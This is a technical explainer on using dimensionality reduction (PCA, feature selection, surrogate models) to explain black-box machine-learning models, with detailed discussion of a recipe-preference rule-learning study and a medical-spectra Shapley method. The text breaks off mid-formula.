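# Dimensionality reduction for explaining complex machine-learning models

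## How reducing dimensions helps to explain a model

Dimensionality reduction replaces many variables with fewer while keeping some chosen property of the data or of the model that uses them. Statisticians use it to compress data, remove noise and plot tables with hundreds of columns in two dimensions. In machine learning, it has also become a tool for explaining black-box models. These are trained models whose predictions people can observe but whose workings they cannot readily follow, and large neural networks are the usual example. Such a model may take hundreds or thousands of variables (also called features) as input. An explanation that covers all of them takes long to compute, and few people can read it. Reduction eases both problems, but it also discards information, and the smaller version may no longer behave like the original.

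### Why many variables are a problem

The time required is easiest to see with Shapley values, a standard way to explain a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. In an explanation, the variables are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all combinations of the other variables. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values.

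Suppose a model estimates the monthly rent of a flat from its size and its location. With neither known the estimate is 1,000 euros, with size alone 1,400, with location alone 1,200, and with both 2,000. Size adds 400 if it comes first and 800 if it comes after location, so its Shapley value is 600. Location adds 200 or 600, which averages to 400. Together they account for the full difference of 1,000 euros. For n variables, with v(S) as the prediction when only the variables in the set S are known, the general formula is

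φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i. Computing it exactly therefore requires the model's output for up to 2ⁿ combinations of the n variables, which is 4 for two variables, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. If each evaluation takes a tenth of a second, evaluating every combination takes about 29 hours for twenty variables and more than three years for thirty.

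Most models cannot run with a variable missing, so the analyst has to fill the gap, either with reference values chosen regardless of the known variables or with values typical of cases where the known variables are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods are equivalent only when the variables are independent. When variables are correlated, the same model and input yield different Shapley values depending on the method.

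In practice, analysts rarely evaluate every combination of variables, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. One alternative is sampling, which evaluates some of the combinations and estimates the rest. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compares such estimators at roughly 100 evaluations per variable. On a crime dataset with 101 variables, that came to 11,126 evaluations, where an exact calculation would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The quality of the estimate still depends heavily on the method. Plain permutation sampling, which adds the variables in random orders, had a mean squared error of 2.7 on this dataset, compared with 0.13 for the method the paper proposes. That method evaluates each combination together with its complement, because Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter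 and colleagues (2026) also use earlier results to choose each new pair. This is worthwhile when a single evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

The other exception is models built from decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an exact algorithm whose running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. A later variant, described in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), needs time proportional to only L·D for one tree. The algorithm avoids the exponential term by following the branches of the tree, which is also why it does not work for every kind of model, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes. Reducing dimensions is thus one of several ways to compute Shapley values faster. It remains useful alongside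 sampling, since at 100 evaluations per variable, fewer variables mean fewer evaluations in total.

A faster algorithm does not help the reader, who still faces a list of several hundred contributions. The best evidence on this comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that had either two or eight variables, and whose coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same predictions. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were best at guessing what the model would predict.

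That advantage did not lead to better decisions, as the same participants followed the model no more closely when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the model's coefficients, whether two or eight, also made people less likely to correct a large error on an apartment with an unusual layout. This difference essentially disappeared when the experimenters added a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that information overload was the cause. A short explanation therefore helps people anticipate a model's predictions, but there is much less reason to think that it helps them catch its mistakes.

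Smaller studies also suggest that longer explanations work less well. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In *CoAX* (2026), which used simulated users, understanding fell as the number of displayed attributes rose, but it fell less when the users also received each attribute's importance. So the difficulty depends on the form of the explanation as well as the number of variables.

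### Keeping variables or building new ones

Feature selection keeps some of the original variables and drops the rest, whereas feature extraction builds new variables from the original ones. Given a patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure, selection might keep the systolic reading, while extraction might form a weighted average of the two. Selection preserves the names and units of the variables it keeps, but loses any information that only the dropped variables contained. Extraction can retain some information from every variable, but the new variables may not correspond to anything a doctor or an engineer has a name for.

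*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from examples with written explanations. Some explanations left out details that did not affect the outcome, which loosely resembles selection. Others merged details with the same effect into one, such as "water or mud", which is closer to extraction. Compared with full explanations, merging raised accuracy on new examples, but omission alone did not raise it significantly. Participants whose explanations combined both answered faster than those with the full version. Some groups had fewer than 20 people, and "water or mud" is far easier to read than a weighted sum of fifty variables, but the result gives some reason to doubt that dropping variables is always the clearer option.

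### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best-known form of feature extraction. It finds uncorrelated directions in the data and orders them by how much of the variance each captures.

The derivation is short. Subtract the mean from each variable, and let C be the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A direction is a vector w of length 1, and the data projected onto w have variance wᵀCw. PCA seeks the w that makes this variance as large as possible. Maximising wᵀCw under the condition wᵀw = 1, with λ as the Lagrange multiplier, gives

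Cw = λw

So w has to be an eigenvector of C, a vector that C stretches without turning, and the variance along it equals the eigenvalue λ. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The entries of w are the loadings, the weights of the original variables in the component. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so dividing the sum of the kept components' eigenvalues by that total gives the explained variance.

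If two variables have the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], its eigenvalues solve (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, which gives 3 and 1. The first principal component has loadings of 0.71 and 0.71, so it is proportional to the sum of the two variables. The second has loadings of 0.71 and −0.71, so it is proportional to their difference. The first component explains 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the variance, so an analyst might keep it and drop the second.

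An explanation in terms of this component must then be translated back into the original variables, which is called back-projection. If a simple rule gives the component a weight of 3, back-projection multiplies that weight by the loadings to give each original variable a weight of about 2.1. The reduction also loses information. An input that lies 2 above the mean on the first variable and at the mean on the second, written (2, 0), has a score of 1.41 on the first component. The input (1, 1) has the same score, so the two cannot be told apart after the reduction. An explanation based on this component would therefore fail for a model that computes the difference between the variables, because the component with the most variance in the data is not necessarily the one that most affects the output.

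How many components to keep is a matter of convention. The Kaiser rule applies to standardised data, in which every variable has a variance of 1. It keeps the components with an eigenvalue of at least 1, so each one carries at least as much variance as a single original variable. In the example, standardising turns the matrix into [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and the rule keeps one component. Without standardisation, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the rule would have kept both components. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of recipe preferences, used the rule to reduce 47 features to 17 components.

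Another common convention is to keep enough components to explain 90 or 95% of the variance. Wani (2025), in *Comprehensive review of dimensionality reduction algorithms*, objects that such rules equate variance with structure, which is often wrong for sparse or noisy data. Wani also says that a two-dimensional plot of single-cell data on more than 20,000 genes may preserve less than 0.1% of the variance and still show attractive clusters.

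PCA is linear, so it misses curved patterns, and its results depend strongly on how the variables are scaled. Newer nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP handle curved patterns better, but their standard versions have no inverse from the reduced coordinates back to the original variables. This is a serious drawback when explaining a model, though it hardly matters for drawing a picture, and it is partly why PCA, a much older method, is still used.

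### Surrogate models

Many explanations rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the outputs of the black-box model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the black-box model as a teacher and the surrogate as its imitator, which is a small decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula with few terms. The analyst collects a set of inputs, records the black-box model's prediction for each, and trains the surrogate on those predictions instead of the true answers. The analyst then uses a second set of inputs to test how often the two models agree.

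A global surrogate has to imitate the model wherever people intend to use it, while a local surrogate has to imitate it only near one input. LIME, a widely used local method, varies an input slightly, queries the model on the variations and fits a simple formula to the results. Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation of either kind as a model of low complexity that closely approximates the black-box model on a given region of inputs. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a perfect copy of a neural network approximates it closely but explains nothing, because the copy is as complex as the original.

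### Four places to reduce

Dimensionality reduction can apply to the model's training inputs, the inputs of a surrogate model, the units in which an explanation is stated, or the model's internal activations. This choice determines whether the explanation still describes the original model.

When developers reduce the training inputs, they produce a new model that takes only the reduced variables. An explanation of that model can be entirely correct, and if the new model is the one in use, nothing more is needed. But if a hospital or a bank already runs a model with all the variables, the explanation does not apply to that model, because the two may rely on different things even if they are equally accurate.

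Reducing the inputs of a surrogate doesn't change the black-box model, which the analyst is still explaining, but only through an imitation. The reduction also limits how closely the surrogate can match the model. In the PCA example, a model that subtracts the second variable from the first returns 2 for the input (2, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). Both inputs have the same first component, so a surrogate that uses only that component must return the same answer for both, however well the analyst trains it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, find the same weakness in LIME, which gives the same explanation to inputs with the same simplified description, even though the model's predictions for them may differ.

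To reduce the units of explanation, the analyst switches whole groups of variables on and off together. An image of 50,000 pixels might be divided into ten regions, so that exact Shapley values need 1,024 evaluations. The explanation is coarser, but it still describes the original model, which runs on full-size inputs. An image with half its regions greyed out may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained, so the predictions for it may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in normal use. Grouping also changes the Shapley values. If a prediction rises by 1 only when three variables are all present, each has a Shapley value of one third. If two of them are merged into one unit, that unit receives one half, although their separate values add up to two thirds.

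Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally for a given input. An analyst may reduce their dimensions only to inspect them, for instance by plotting their first two principal components. This leaves the network unchanged, so the plot describes part of the original model. The analyst may instead put the reduced activations back into the network and let it finish the computation. This alters the network, so the findings apply to the original only to the extent that the two networks behave alike.

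### Fidelity and its baseline

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate, a simplified model or an explanation matches the behaviour of the original model. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same answer. For a model f that predicts a number, a common measure of the fidelity of a surrogate g is

R² = 1 − mean[(f(x) − g(x))²] / variance of f(x)

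A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A surrogate that always returns the model's average prediction scores 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out that a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction.

Any such figure holds only for a particular set of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanation ignores marsupials, which is reasonable in North America but misleading in Australia. The figure also holds only for the behaviour the analyst compared. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that models can agree in their predictions without agreeing in which inputs those predictions depend on. For instance, if two variables nearly always rise and fall together, a model may use one and its surrogate the other, and their outputs will hardly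 differ.

A surrogate can have high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the model it explains, and still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then a linear surrogate to imitate the network. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs. Fidelity also requires an explanation to reproduce the model's errors.

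Stability is also separate from fidelity. LIME draws its variations at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different weights, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* therefore scores stability separately. A rule that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but may be quite unfaithful. Readability differs from fidelity too. In the apartment experiments, the eight coefficients on the screen were the model itself, so nothing was missing, but people still found that model harder to predict than the one with two. Dasgupta and colleagues see a general trade-off between simple explanations and faithful ones.

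A fidelity score for a classifier also needs a baseline. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications, approving 700 and refusing 300. A surrogate that always approves agrees with the model on 700 of them, so its fidelity is 70%, but it explains nothing about why the model refuses anyone. A surrogate with a fidelity of 75% therefore improves on this constant rule by only 5 of a possible 30 percentage points, or one sixth. If the model had approved half of the applications, the constant rule would have scored 50%, and a fidelity of 75% would have been half of the possible improvement.

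Calculating fidelity separately for each answer reveals the problem, because the constant rule scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this per-class calculation as an option for unbalanced data.

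## Recipe preferences explained by logical rules

Fossemò and colleagues trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, then learned a short list of logical rules to approximate each network. In the largest experiment, the search for rules took more than six hours per network, and PCA cut this to less than half a minute. They also measured how well the rules agreed with the network and with what people said they liked to eat.

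### The recipes and the networks

The recipes come from GialloZafferano, an Italian cooking website. The researchers took the 100 recipes with the most votes and sorted their 277 ingredients into 36 classes, such as dry pasta, and 12 broader meta-classes, such as pasta. They also recorded each recipe's course, cost, difficulty, preparation time and cooking methods.

Fifty-four people each ranked 21 of the recipes, in three overlapping lists of ten. For each of the 210 possible pairs, a label recorded whether the person preferred the first recipe, preferred the second, or was uncertain. Someone who ranked carbonara above risotto in one list and risotto above lasagne in another presumably prefers carbonara to lasagne. A pair counted as uncertain if the lists contradicted each other or if no such chain of rankings connected the two recipes. The "uncertain" label therefore covers missing information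 as well as real indifference, and it applied to 17.44% of pairs on average.

Each person had a separate network, trained on 157 of the pairs and tested on the other 53. Average accuracy was 82.72%. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022) also tried two simpler kinds of model, which reached 77% and 74%.

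The networks already relied on PCA, taking each recipe as 17 components derived from the 36 classes. To speed up the surrogate, the researchers reduced its inputs separately. They had also simplified those inputs before any PCA by giving the rule learner the 12 meta-classes instead of the 36 classes. Butter and cheese, for instance, both belong to the dairy meta-class. If a network treats them differently, no rule can express the difference, even in the experiments that the study lists as "no PCA".

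### Rules with costs and priorities

The rule learner is ILASP, short for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs. It produces logic programs from examples, and the part of the language that matters here is the weak constraint. A hard constraint forbids something, whereas a weak constraint permits it at a cost. One weak constraint from the recipe study is

`:~ value(stewing, V1). [V1@4, V1]`

V1 is the importance of stewing in a recipe, and the number after the @ sign is a priority level. The more a recipe relies on stewing, the higher its cost at level 4. A minus sign before the weight would turn the cost into a reward. Of two recipes, the one with the lower cost is preferred.

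*Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015), which introduced a way to learn such rules, compares penalties at the highest level first and moves down a level only if there is a tie. Penalties at different levels are therefore not added together. One worked example in the recipe study reverses the order, but the study's general definition is the same.

Fossemò and colleagues give the following as a typical set of rules for one network:

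| Priority level | Property of the recipe | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dairy products in a first course | Cost |
| 4 | Stewing | Cost |
| 3 | Difficulty | Reward |
| 2 | Meat | Reward |
| 1 | Vegetables | Reward |

If two second courses, neither of them stewed, have difficulties of 3 and 2, they tie at levels 5 and 4, and level 3 favours the harder recipe. The comparison stops there, even if the easier recipe contains far more meat and vegetables. A reader could easily take the last rule to mean that this person likes vegetables, but vegetables matter only when all the higher levels are tied. The researchers expect people without technical training to understand such rules once someone has put them into ordinary language. Neither version of the study tested this on readers.

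The rules predict "uncertain" only if two recipes tie at every level. Such ties arise naturally in *Ordering Examples*, a page of ILASP's manual, where a traveller wants first to avoid walking through high-crime areas, then to take few buses, then to walk as little as possible. Two journeys that each consist of two bus rides tie on all three counts, however long the rides are. Ties are less likely between recipes because they contain varying amounts of many ingredients. Fossemò and colleagues had already observed in 2022 that ILASP predicted uncertain pairs poorly for this reason.

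### Why the search takes so long

Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe the search. ILASP first lists every rule that the permitted conditions, weights and levels allow. Any set of these rules is a possible program, and ILASP looks for the one that minimises

length of the program + penalties for the examples it gets wrong

The length of a weak constraint is the number of conditions in it. In the recipe study's explanations of a whole network, each wrong pair had a penalty of 1, so a rule with one condition was worth adding only if it corrected more than one pair.

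The number of possible programs grows very quickly with the number of features. In a small example from the recipe study, one feature with four possible weights and two priority levels gives eight rules; with five levels it would give 20. At that rate, 48 features would give 960 rules, and there are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose five of them. Fifteen features would give 300 rules and about 20 billion ways to choose five. ILASP can rule out many programs at once without testing each one, but all the versions that Law and colleagues describe start by computing the full list of rules, and none works well when that list is long.

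More examples also slow the search down. Later versions of ILASP save time by working with a few relevant examples and adding another only when the current program fails on it. This is efficient if the program has to fit every example. But if the program may get some examples wrong at a penalty, as in the recipe study, a single failure does not justify a new rule, and ILASP may have to collect many similar failures before a change is worthwhile. A related system, FastLAS, avoids listing all the rules, but it does not yet learn weak constraints from comparisons between items, so Fossemò and colleagues reduced the features instead.

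### Two ways of using PCA

What the researchers call indirect PCA is a form of feature selection. They run PCA on the recipes, look at the first n components, and keep a feature if its loading in at least one of them is unusually large:

|wᵢⱼ| ≥ μⱼ + 2σⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the loading of feature i in component j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute loadings in that component. The absolute loadings roughly followed a gamma distribution with shape 1.3 and scale 0.1, which has a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.11. This gives a threshold of about 0.36, so the method keeps a feature with a loading of −0.4 and drops one whose loadings never exceed 0.2 in absolute value. The 2022 version by Fossemò and colleagues compared the loadings without taking absolute values, so it would also have dropped the feature with a loading of −0.4.

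About 5% of the features passed the threshold in each component. Of the 48 features the researchers count, 15 remained with eight components and 34 with 17 components. ILASP then learned rules about these features, using their original names.

The criterion does not depend on anyone's preferences. On standardised data, the leading components mostly describe groups of features that vary together. A feature that varies independently of the others tends to have small loadings in these components, so indirect PCA is likely to drop it, even though the remaining features cannot replace it. The procedure could remove mushrooms, for example, even if someone chooses dishes mainly by whether they contain them.

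Direct PCA is a form of feature extraction. ILASP receives each recipe's scores on the components and learns rules about those scores, such as a penalty at level 1 that rises with the score on a given component. A cook could not interpret such a rule, so the researchers translate it afterwards by naming the features whose loadings in that component pass the same threshold. The resulting list is short but omits much of the component. A component's squared loadings add up to 1, so if only two features reach the threshold, each with a loading of 0.4, they account for only 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 of the total.

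In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues left this translation for later work. The 2026 paper describes it for the first eight components, although the experiments used as many as 20, and reports no separate fidelity for the translated rules. The fidelity figures for direct PCA therefore measure how well the rules about components imitate the network, and the translated rules may be less faithful.

### Explaining a whole network

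For a global explanation, Fossemò and colleagues drew random pairs of recipes, recorded the network's answer for each pair, and had ILASP learn at most five rules from the answers. They then compared the rules with the network on 105 other pairs. They did this for ten of the 54 users. The average results with 105 training pairs were as follows.

| Method | Fidelity | Time (seconds) | Rules | Precision against stated tastes |
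|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PCA | 71.62% | 6,102 | 5.0 | 47.66% |
| Indirect, 8 components | 73.65% | 971 | 4.9 | 50.54% |
| Indirect, 17 components | 71.81% | 2,617 | 5.0 | 46.84% |
| Direct, 5 components | 71.81% | 4 | 1.4 | 19.64% |
| Direct, 10 components | 72.44% | 13 | 1.6 | 23.61% |
| Direct, 20 components | 71.11% | 31 | 1.5 | 24.89% |

Indirect PCA with eight components reduced the time from an hour and 42 minutes to 16 minutes. Direct PCA with ten components took 13 seconds, about 475 times faster than no PCA. Fidelity rose slightly in both cases. The larger gain was 2.03 percentage points, or about 21 of the ten networks' combined 1,050 test pairs. Because the gains are small and the paper does not report variation between users, it is safer to conclude that PCA did no visible harm to fidelity than that it improved it.

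That is still surprising, since the first eight components explain only about 49% of the variance and the first 17 about 76%. The researchers call the loss of information negligible, but it isn't if information means variance. They attribute the results to PCA removing noise and letting ILASP focus on what matters most to the network. A simpler possible explanation is that ILASP, limited to five rules and 105 examples, could never have used all the features, and having fewer to choose from gave it fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

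With 190 training pairs, the search took 22,211 seconds (more than six hours) without PCA, 6,802 seconds with indirect PCA on eight components, and 25 seconds with direct PCA on ten. The average times without PCA do not quite fit the exponential growth the paper describes. Going from 45 to 105 pairs multiplied the time by 84, from 72 to 6,102 seconds, but a further increase to 190 pairs multiplied it by less than four. With direct PCA, the increase was close to linear.

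Fidelity fell when the sample grew from 105 pairs to 190. Without PCA it dropped from 71.62% to 64.95%, and it also dropped with every variant of PCA. The researchers compared the samples and found that the 105 pairs happened to resemble the networks' training data more closely than the 190 did. Each network had learned from one person's ranking of 21 recipes, but the random pairs were drawn from all 100, so many included recipes the network had not been trained on, and its output for these may have been erratic. The choice of sample changed fidelity by more than PCA did in any of the global experiments. With 45 pairs and five components, direct PCA reached 70.98% in under two seconds, close to the 71.62% that the search without PCA reached with 105 pairs in an hour and 42 minutes.

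Comparing the two versions of the study also suggests caution about small differences. With 190 pairs, Fossemò and colleagues reported in 2022 a fidelity of 72.09% for direct PCA on ten components and 62.67% for indirect PCA on eight, a gap of more than nine points. In 2026 the figures were 69.33% and 65.78%, a gap of less than four points.

Direct PCA took 31 seconds with 20 components, while indirect PCA took 971 seconds with 15 features, so the number of features alone does not explain the difference in speed. The researchers attribute direct PCA's speed to its components being uncorrelated, which gives ILASP a simpler space to search. The shorter rule sets may also matter. Each component combines several ingredients and cooking methods, so one or two rules about components can replace several about single features, and further rules no longer justify their length. The earliest version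 of ILASP tried short programs before long ones, and that kind of search ends sooner if a short program is enough.

### Agreement with users' stated tastes

The survey had also asked people to rate ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. Fossemò and colleagues used these ratings to check whether the learned rules matched a person's tastes. For each feature in the learned rules, they built a reference rule from the person's rating G. If G was below 5, the reference rule treated the feature as a cost with priority level 5 − G. Otherwise, it treated the feature as a reward with priority level G − 4.

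Suppose ILASP has learned a single rule, a cost for browning at level 1. If the person rated browning 3, then 5 − 3 = 2, and the reference rule is a cost at level 2. The levels differ, but because each set has only one rule, both still rank the recipe with less browning higher. If the person rated browning 7, then 5 − 7 = −2, subtracting 1 gives −3, and the reference rule is a reward at level 3. The two sets then rank every pair of recipes with different amounts of browning in opposite order.

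The researchers apply the learned rules and the reference rules to the test pairs and calculate accuracy, precision and recall. Precision measures how often the reference rules agree when the learned rules give a particular answer. Recall measures how often the learned rules agree when the reference rules give that answer.

Direct PCA does badly on this measure. With ten components and 105 training pairs, the average number of rules fell from 5.0 to 1.6 and precision from 47.66% to 23.61%. Indirect PCA with eight components raised precision slightly, to 50.54%. The networks were the same for every method, so inaccurate networks cannot explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the simplified features lead to rules that are too short and too closely fitted to the training pairs. The translation from components to features could also be responsible, because the ratings concern ingredients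 and cooking methods rather than components. Accuracy, the total share of matching answers, hardly changed on the same comparison, from 57.90% to 57.21%, so the damage is much less obvious from accuracy alone.

The score has weaknesses. The reference rules contain only features that the learned rules already mention, so the score doesn't drop when an explanation omits the ingredient a person cares about most. Ratings are also converted into priorities unevenly. A rating of 1, the strongest dislike, gives a penalty at level 4, while a rating of 10 gives a reward at level 6, one level more than the rules are supposed to have. A neutral 5 counts as a mild liking. The researchers acknowledge that other conversions would be possible. The score is useful for comparing methods, since the same conversion applies to all of them, but a score of 50% does not mean that half of an explanation is true.

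### Explaining single predictions

Fossemò and colleagues produce local explanations much as LIME does. They take one pair of recipes, say carbonara and mushroom risotto, add random noise to the features of both to create 45, 105 or 190 similar pairs, and have ILASP learn rules from the network's answers for these. They then check whether the rules give the same answer as the network for the original pair, repeating this for 100 pairs per user. With indirect PCA on eight components and 105 similar pairs, the result depended heavily on the amount of noise.

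| Standard deviation of the noise | Fidelity | Time (seconds) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.82% | 960 | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | 86.09% | 192 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 96.77% | 4 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 98.06% | 4 | 1.00 |

The high figures at the lowest noise levels are easy to achieve because the network gives nearly all the similar pairs the same answer. A single rule that produces this answer will usually be right for the original pair too, even if it doesn't identify what the network's answer depended on. The researchers suspect overfitting at these levels because agreement with users' stated tastes was best at a noise level of 0.1, which they chose for the comparison with and without PCA.

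For local explanations, fidelity was 79.89% without PCA, 86.09% with indirect PCA on eight components and 94.18% on 17. PCA thus appears to help local explanations much more than global ones. The researchers argue that a single prediction depends on few features, so removing the unimportant ones helps. But this does not explain why fidelity rose more than twice as much with 17 components, which leave 34 of the 48 features, as with eight, which leave only 15.

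The researchers also tested the rules only on the pair at the centre of each neighbourhood, although by their definition a local explanation should approximate the network throughout the neighbourhood. Rules that are right for that pair may fail for slightly different recipes, and such failures would not lower the fidelity figures.

For 5–10% of the original pairs, ILASP returned no rules. This happened mainly when the network had answered "uncertain" for 90–95% of the similar pairs, and it follows from how ILASP scores programs. With no rules, every recipe has a penalty of zero, so every pair is a tie, which means "uncertain". The empty program therefore gets at least 90% of the examples right and has a length of zero, whereas nearly any rule would break ties that ought to remain. The researchers left these cases out of their results because they saw no clear way to test an empty program.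 Under their own definition, however, equal penalties count as a prediction of "uncertain", which they could have compared with the network's answer.

Local explanations also take longer than a global one when many are needed. With indirect PCA on eight components and 190 training pairs, a local explanation took 402 seconds and a global one 6,802 seconds. The global rules apply to any number of pairs, so they take less time overall from about 17 predictions onwards. Explaining all 105 test pairs locally would have taken almost 12 hours. For a single recommendation, however, a local explanation is ready within seven minutes, and its rules match the network more often than the global rules do.

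### How much the fidelity figures mean

The ten users in these experiments had the most accurate networks. In 2022 Fossemò and colleagues said that they studied so few because running times were long, and that they had also looked for users whose answers were the most balanced. A network that has learned a person's tastes well may be easier to summarise in five rules than one that has learned little, so the results may not hold for the other 44 users.

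Precision and recall against the network were also far lower than fidelity. In the global experiments of Fossemò and colleagues, precision stayed near 40%. With 105 training pairs, for example, it was 41.39% without PCA and 42.26% with indirect PCA on eight components. This is partly because the rules rarely produce the answer "uncertain". If the networks gave that answer as often as people did, for about 17% of pairs, rules that never gave it could not exceed a fidelity of 83%. When the researchers raised the maximum number of rules from one to five in a separate test, fidelity rose by 11 to 13%, while precision and recall generally fell by 2 to 9%. The additional rules apparently matched common answers better but rarer ones worse.

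Neither version of the study reports a constant-rule baseline, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If recall weighted each answer by its frequency, it would equal fidelity, which it clearly does not, so it probably gives the three answers equal weight. Without PCA and with 105 pairs, average recall was 42.11%, and the three recalls therefore add up to about 1.263. For that total, fidelity is highest if the rules catch every pair with the most common answer and 26.3% of the pairs with the next most common. With q as the share of the most common answer, this gives

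fidelity ≤ q + 0.263 (1 − q)

For fidelity to reach 71.62%, q must be at least 0.61. A rule that always gave the most common answer would then score about 61%, and the learned rules would have achieved no more than about a quarter of the possible improvement over it. This estimate is imprecise because the figures are averages over ten users, but it makes 72% fidelity look much less impressive.

The same reasoning helps explain the local results. With the least noise and 105 similar pairs, fidelity was 98.06% but recall was only 68.43%. This is roughly what we would expect if the rules were right about nearly every preference and wrong about nearly every uncertain pair, because recalls of 1, 1 and 0 average 67%. In that case, fidelity could be so high only if few uncertain pairs were left in the test, and excluding the empty programs had probably removed many of them.

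The researchers also had ILASP learn from people's own answers rather than from a network's predictions. With indirect PCA on eight components, its rules predicted 77.52% of the held-out answers correctly, but the search took 155,306 seconds (about 43 hours). Direct PCA with ten components reached 71.80% in 25 seconds. The networks' average accuracy was 82.72%, though that figure covers more users. If five readable rules come within about five percentage points of a network's accuracy, some applications could use the rules to make the predictions and would have no separate black-box model to explain.

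## Medical spectra explained through principal components

Fossemò and colleagues translated their rules about components into rules about ingredients, but did not measure how much fidelity was lost. Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues (2026) make this kind of translation the central step of *SHAPCA*. They train a classifier on ten components of a medical spectrum, compute a Shapley value for each component, and project these values back onto the original wavelengths. The resulting maps agree better between retrained models than ordinary SHAP maps. However, the classifiers are less accurate, and the study does not test whether the maps describe them correctly.

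### The spectra

A spectrum records the intensity of light at hundreds or thousands of closely spaced wavelengths, and its peaks and dips indicate which substances a sample contains. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser illuminates the sample, and a small part of the light returns at a different wavelength. The change depends on how the molecules vibrate, and chemists express it as a wavenumber, in cm⁻¹. In diffuse reflectance spectroscopy, the instrument shines white light on a surface and measures how much returns at each wavelength.

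The Raman dataset has 484 spectra from 77 patients, about six per patient. Both counts include a class that Zhang and colleagues then excluded. The two remaining classes are healthy (H) and PML, which probably stands for potentially malignant lesions. The reflectance dataset has 5,215 spectra: 1,000 each of muscle, cartilage, bone marrow, cortical bone and trabecular bone, and 215 of the cement that surgeons use to anchor artificial joints.

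*Extended-wavelength diffuse reflectance spectroscopy dataset of animal tissues for bone-related biomedical applications* (Li, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reflectance data were collected. The tissue came from sheep, two days after slaughter, and each spectrum has 1,531 wavelength channels. The researchers hope such measurements will one day guide surgeons, for example when removing old cement from a hip. They warn that dead tissue differs from living tissue in its blood, water, fat and oxygen, so the findings may not apply to patients.

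Neighbouring wavelengths carry almost the same information, because a peak is much wider than the gap between two measurements. This can split the importance of one peak among many wavelengths. Suppose a model estimates fat content from the average of 20 neighbouring wavelengths, and fat raises a prediction by 0.2. Each of the 20 wavelengths then has a Shapley value of 0.01. An unrelated wavelength with a value of 0.02 ranks above all of them, although the band as a whole matters ten times as much. A retrained model may also pick different wavelengths from the same band, so its explanation looks different even though it uses the same chemistry.

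An example in *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME* (Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues, 2024) shows how confusing SHAP contributions for single wavenumbers can be. A neural network identified a sample of sesame oil from its intensities at 584 wavenumbers. Three adjacent wavenumbers, 1658, 1661 and 1664 cm⁻¹, belong to the same peak, yet the middle one had the second-largest positive contribution and its two neighbours had the two largest negative ones. The nine largest contributions together made up only 35% or 43% of the difference between this prediction and the average one, depending on the SHAP estimation method. Even so, SHAP was the most common method in the 21 studies that Contreras and Bocklitz (2024) reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*. They argue that researchers should explain whole bands instead of single intensities.

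### From a spectrum to ten contributions

Ordinary PCA gives nearly every wavelength some loading in every component, so back-projection would spread each contribution over the entire spectrum. SHAPCA therefore uses sparse PCA, which makes many loadings exactly zero. In its standard form, sparse PCA minimises

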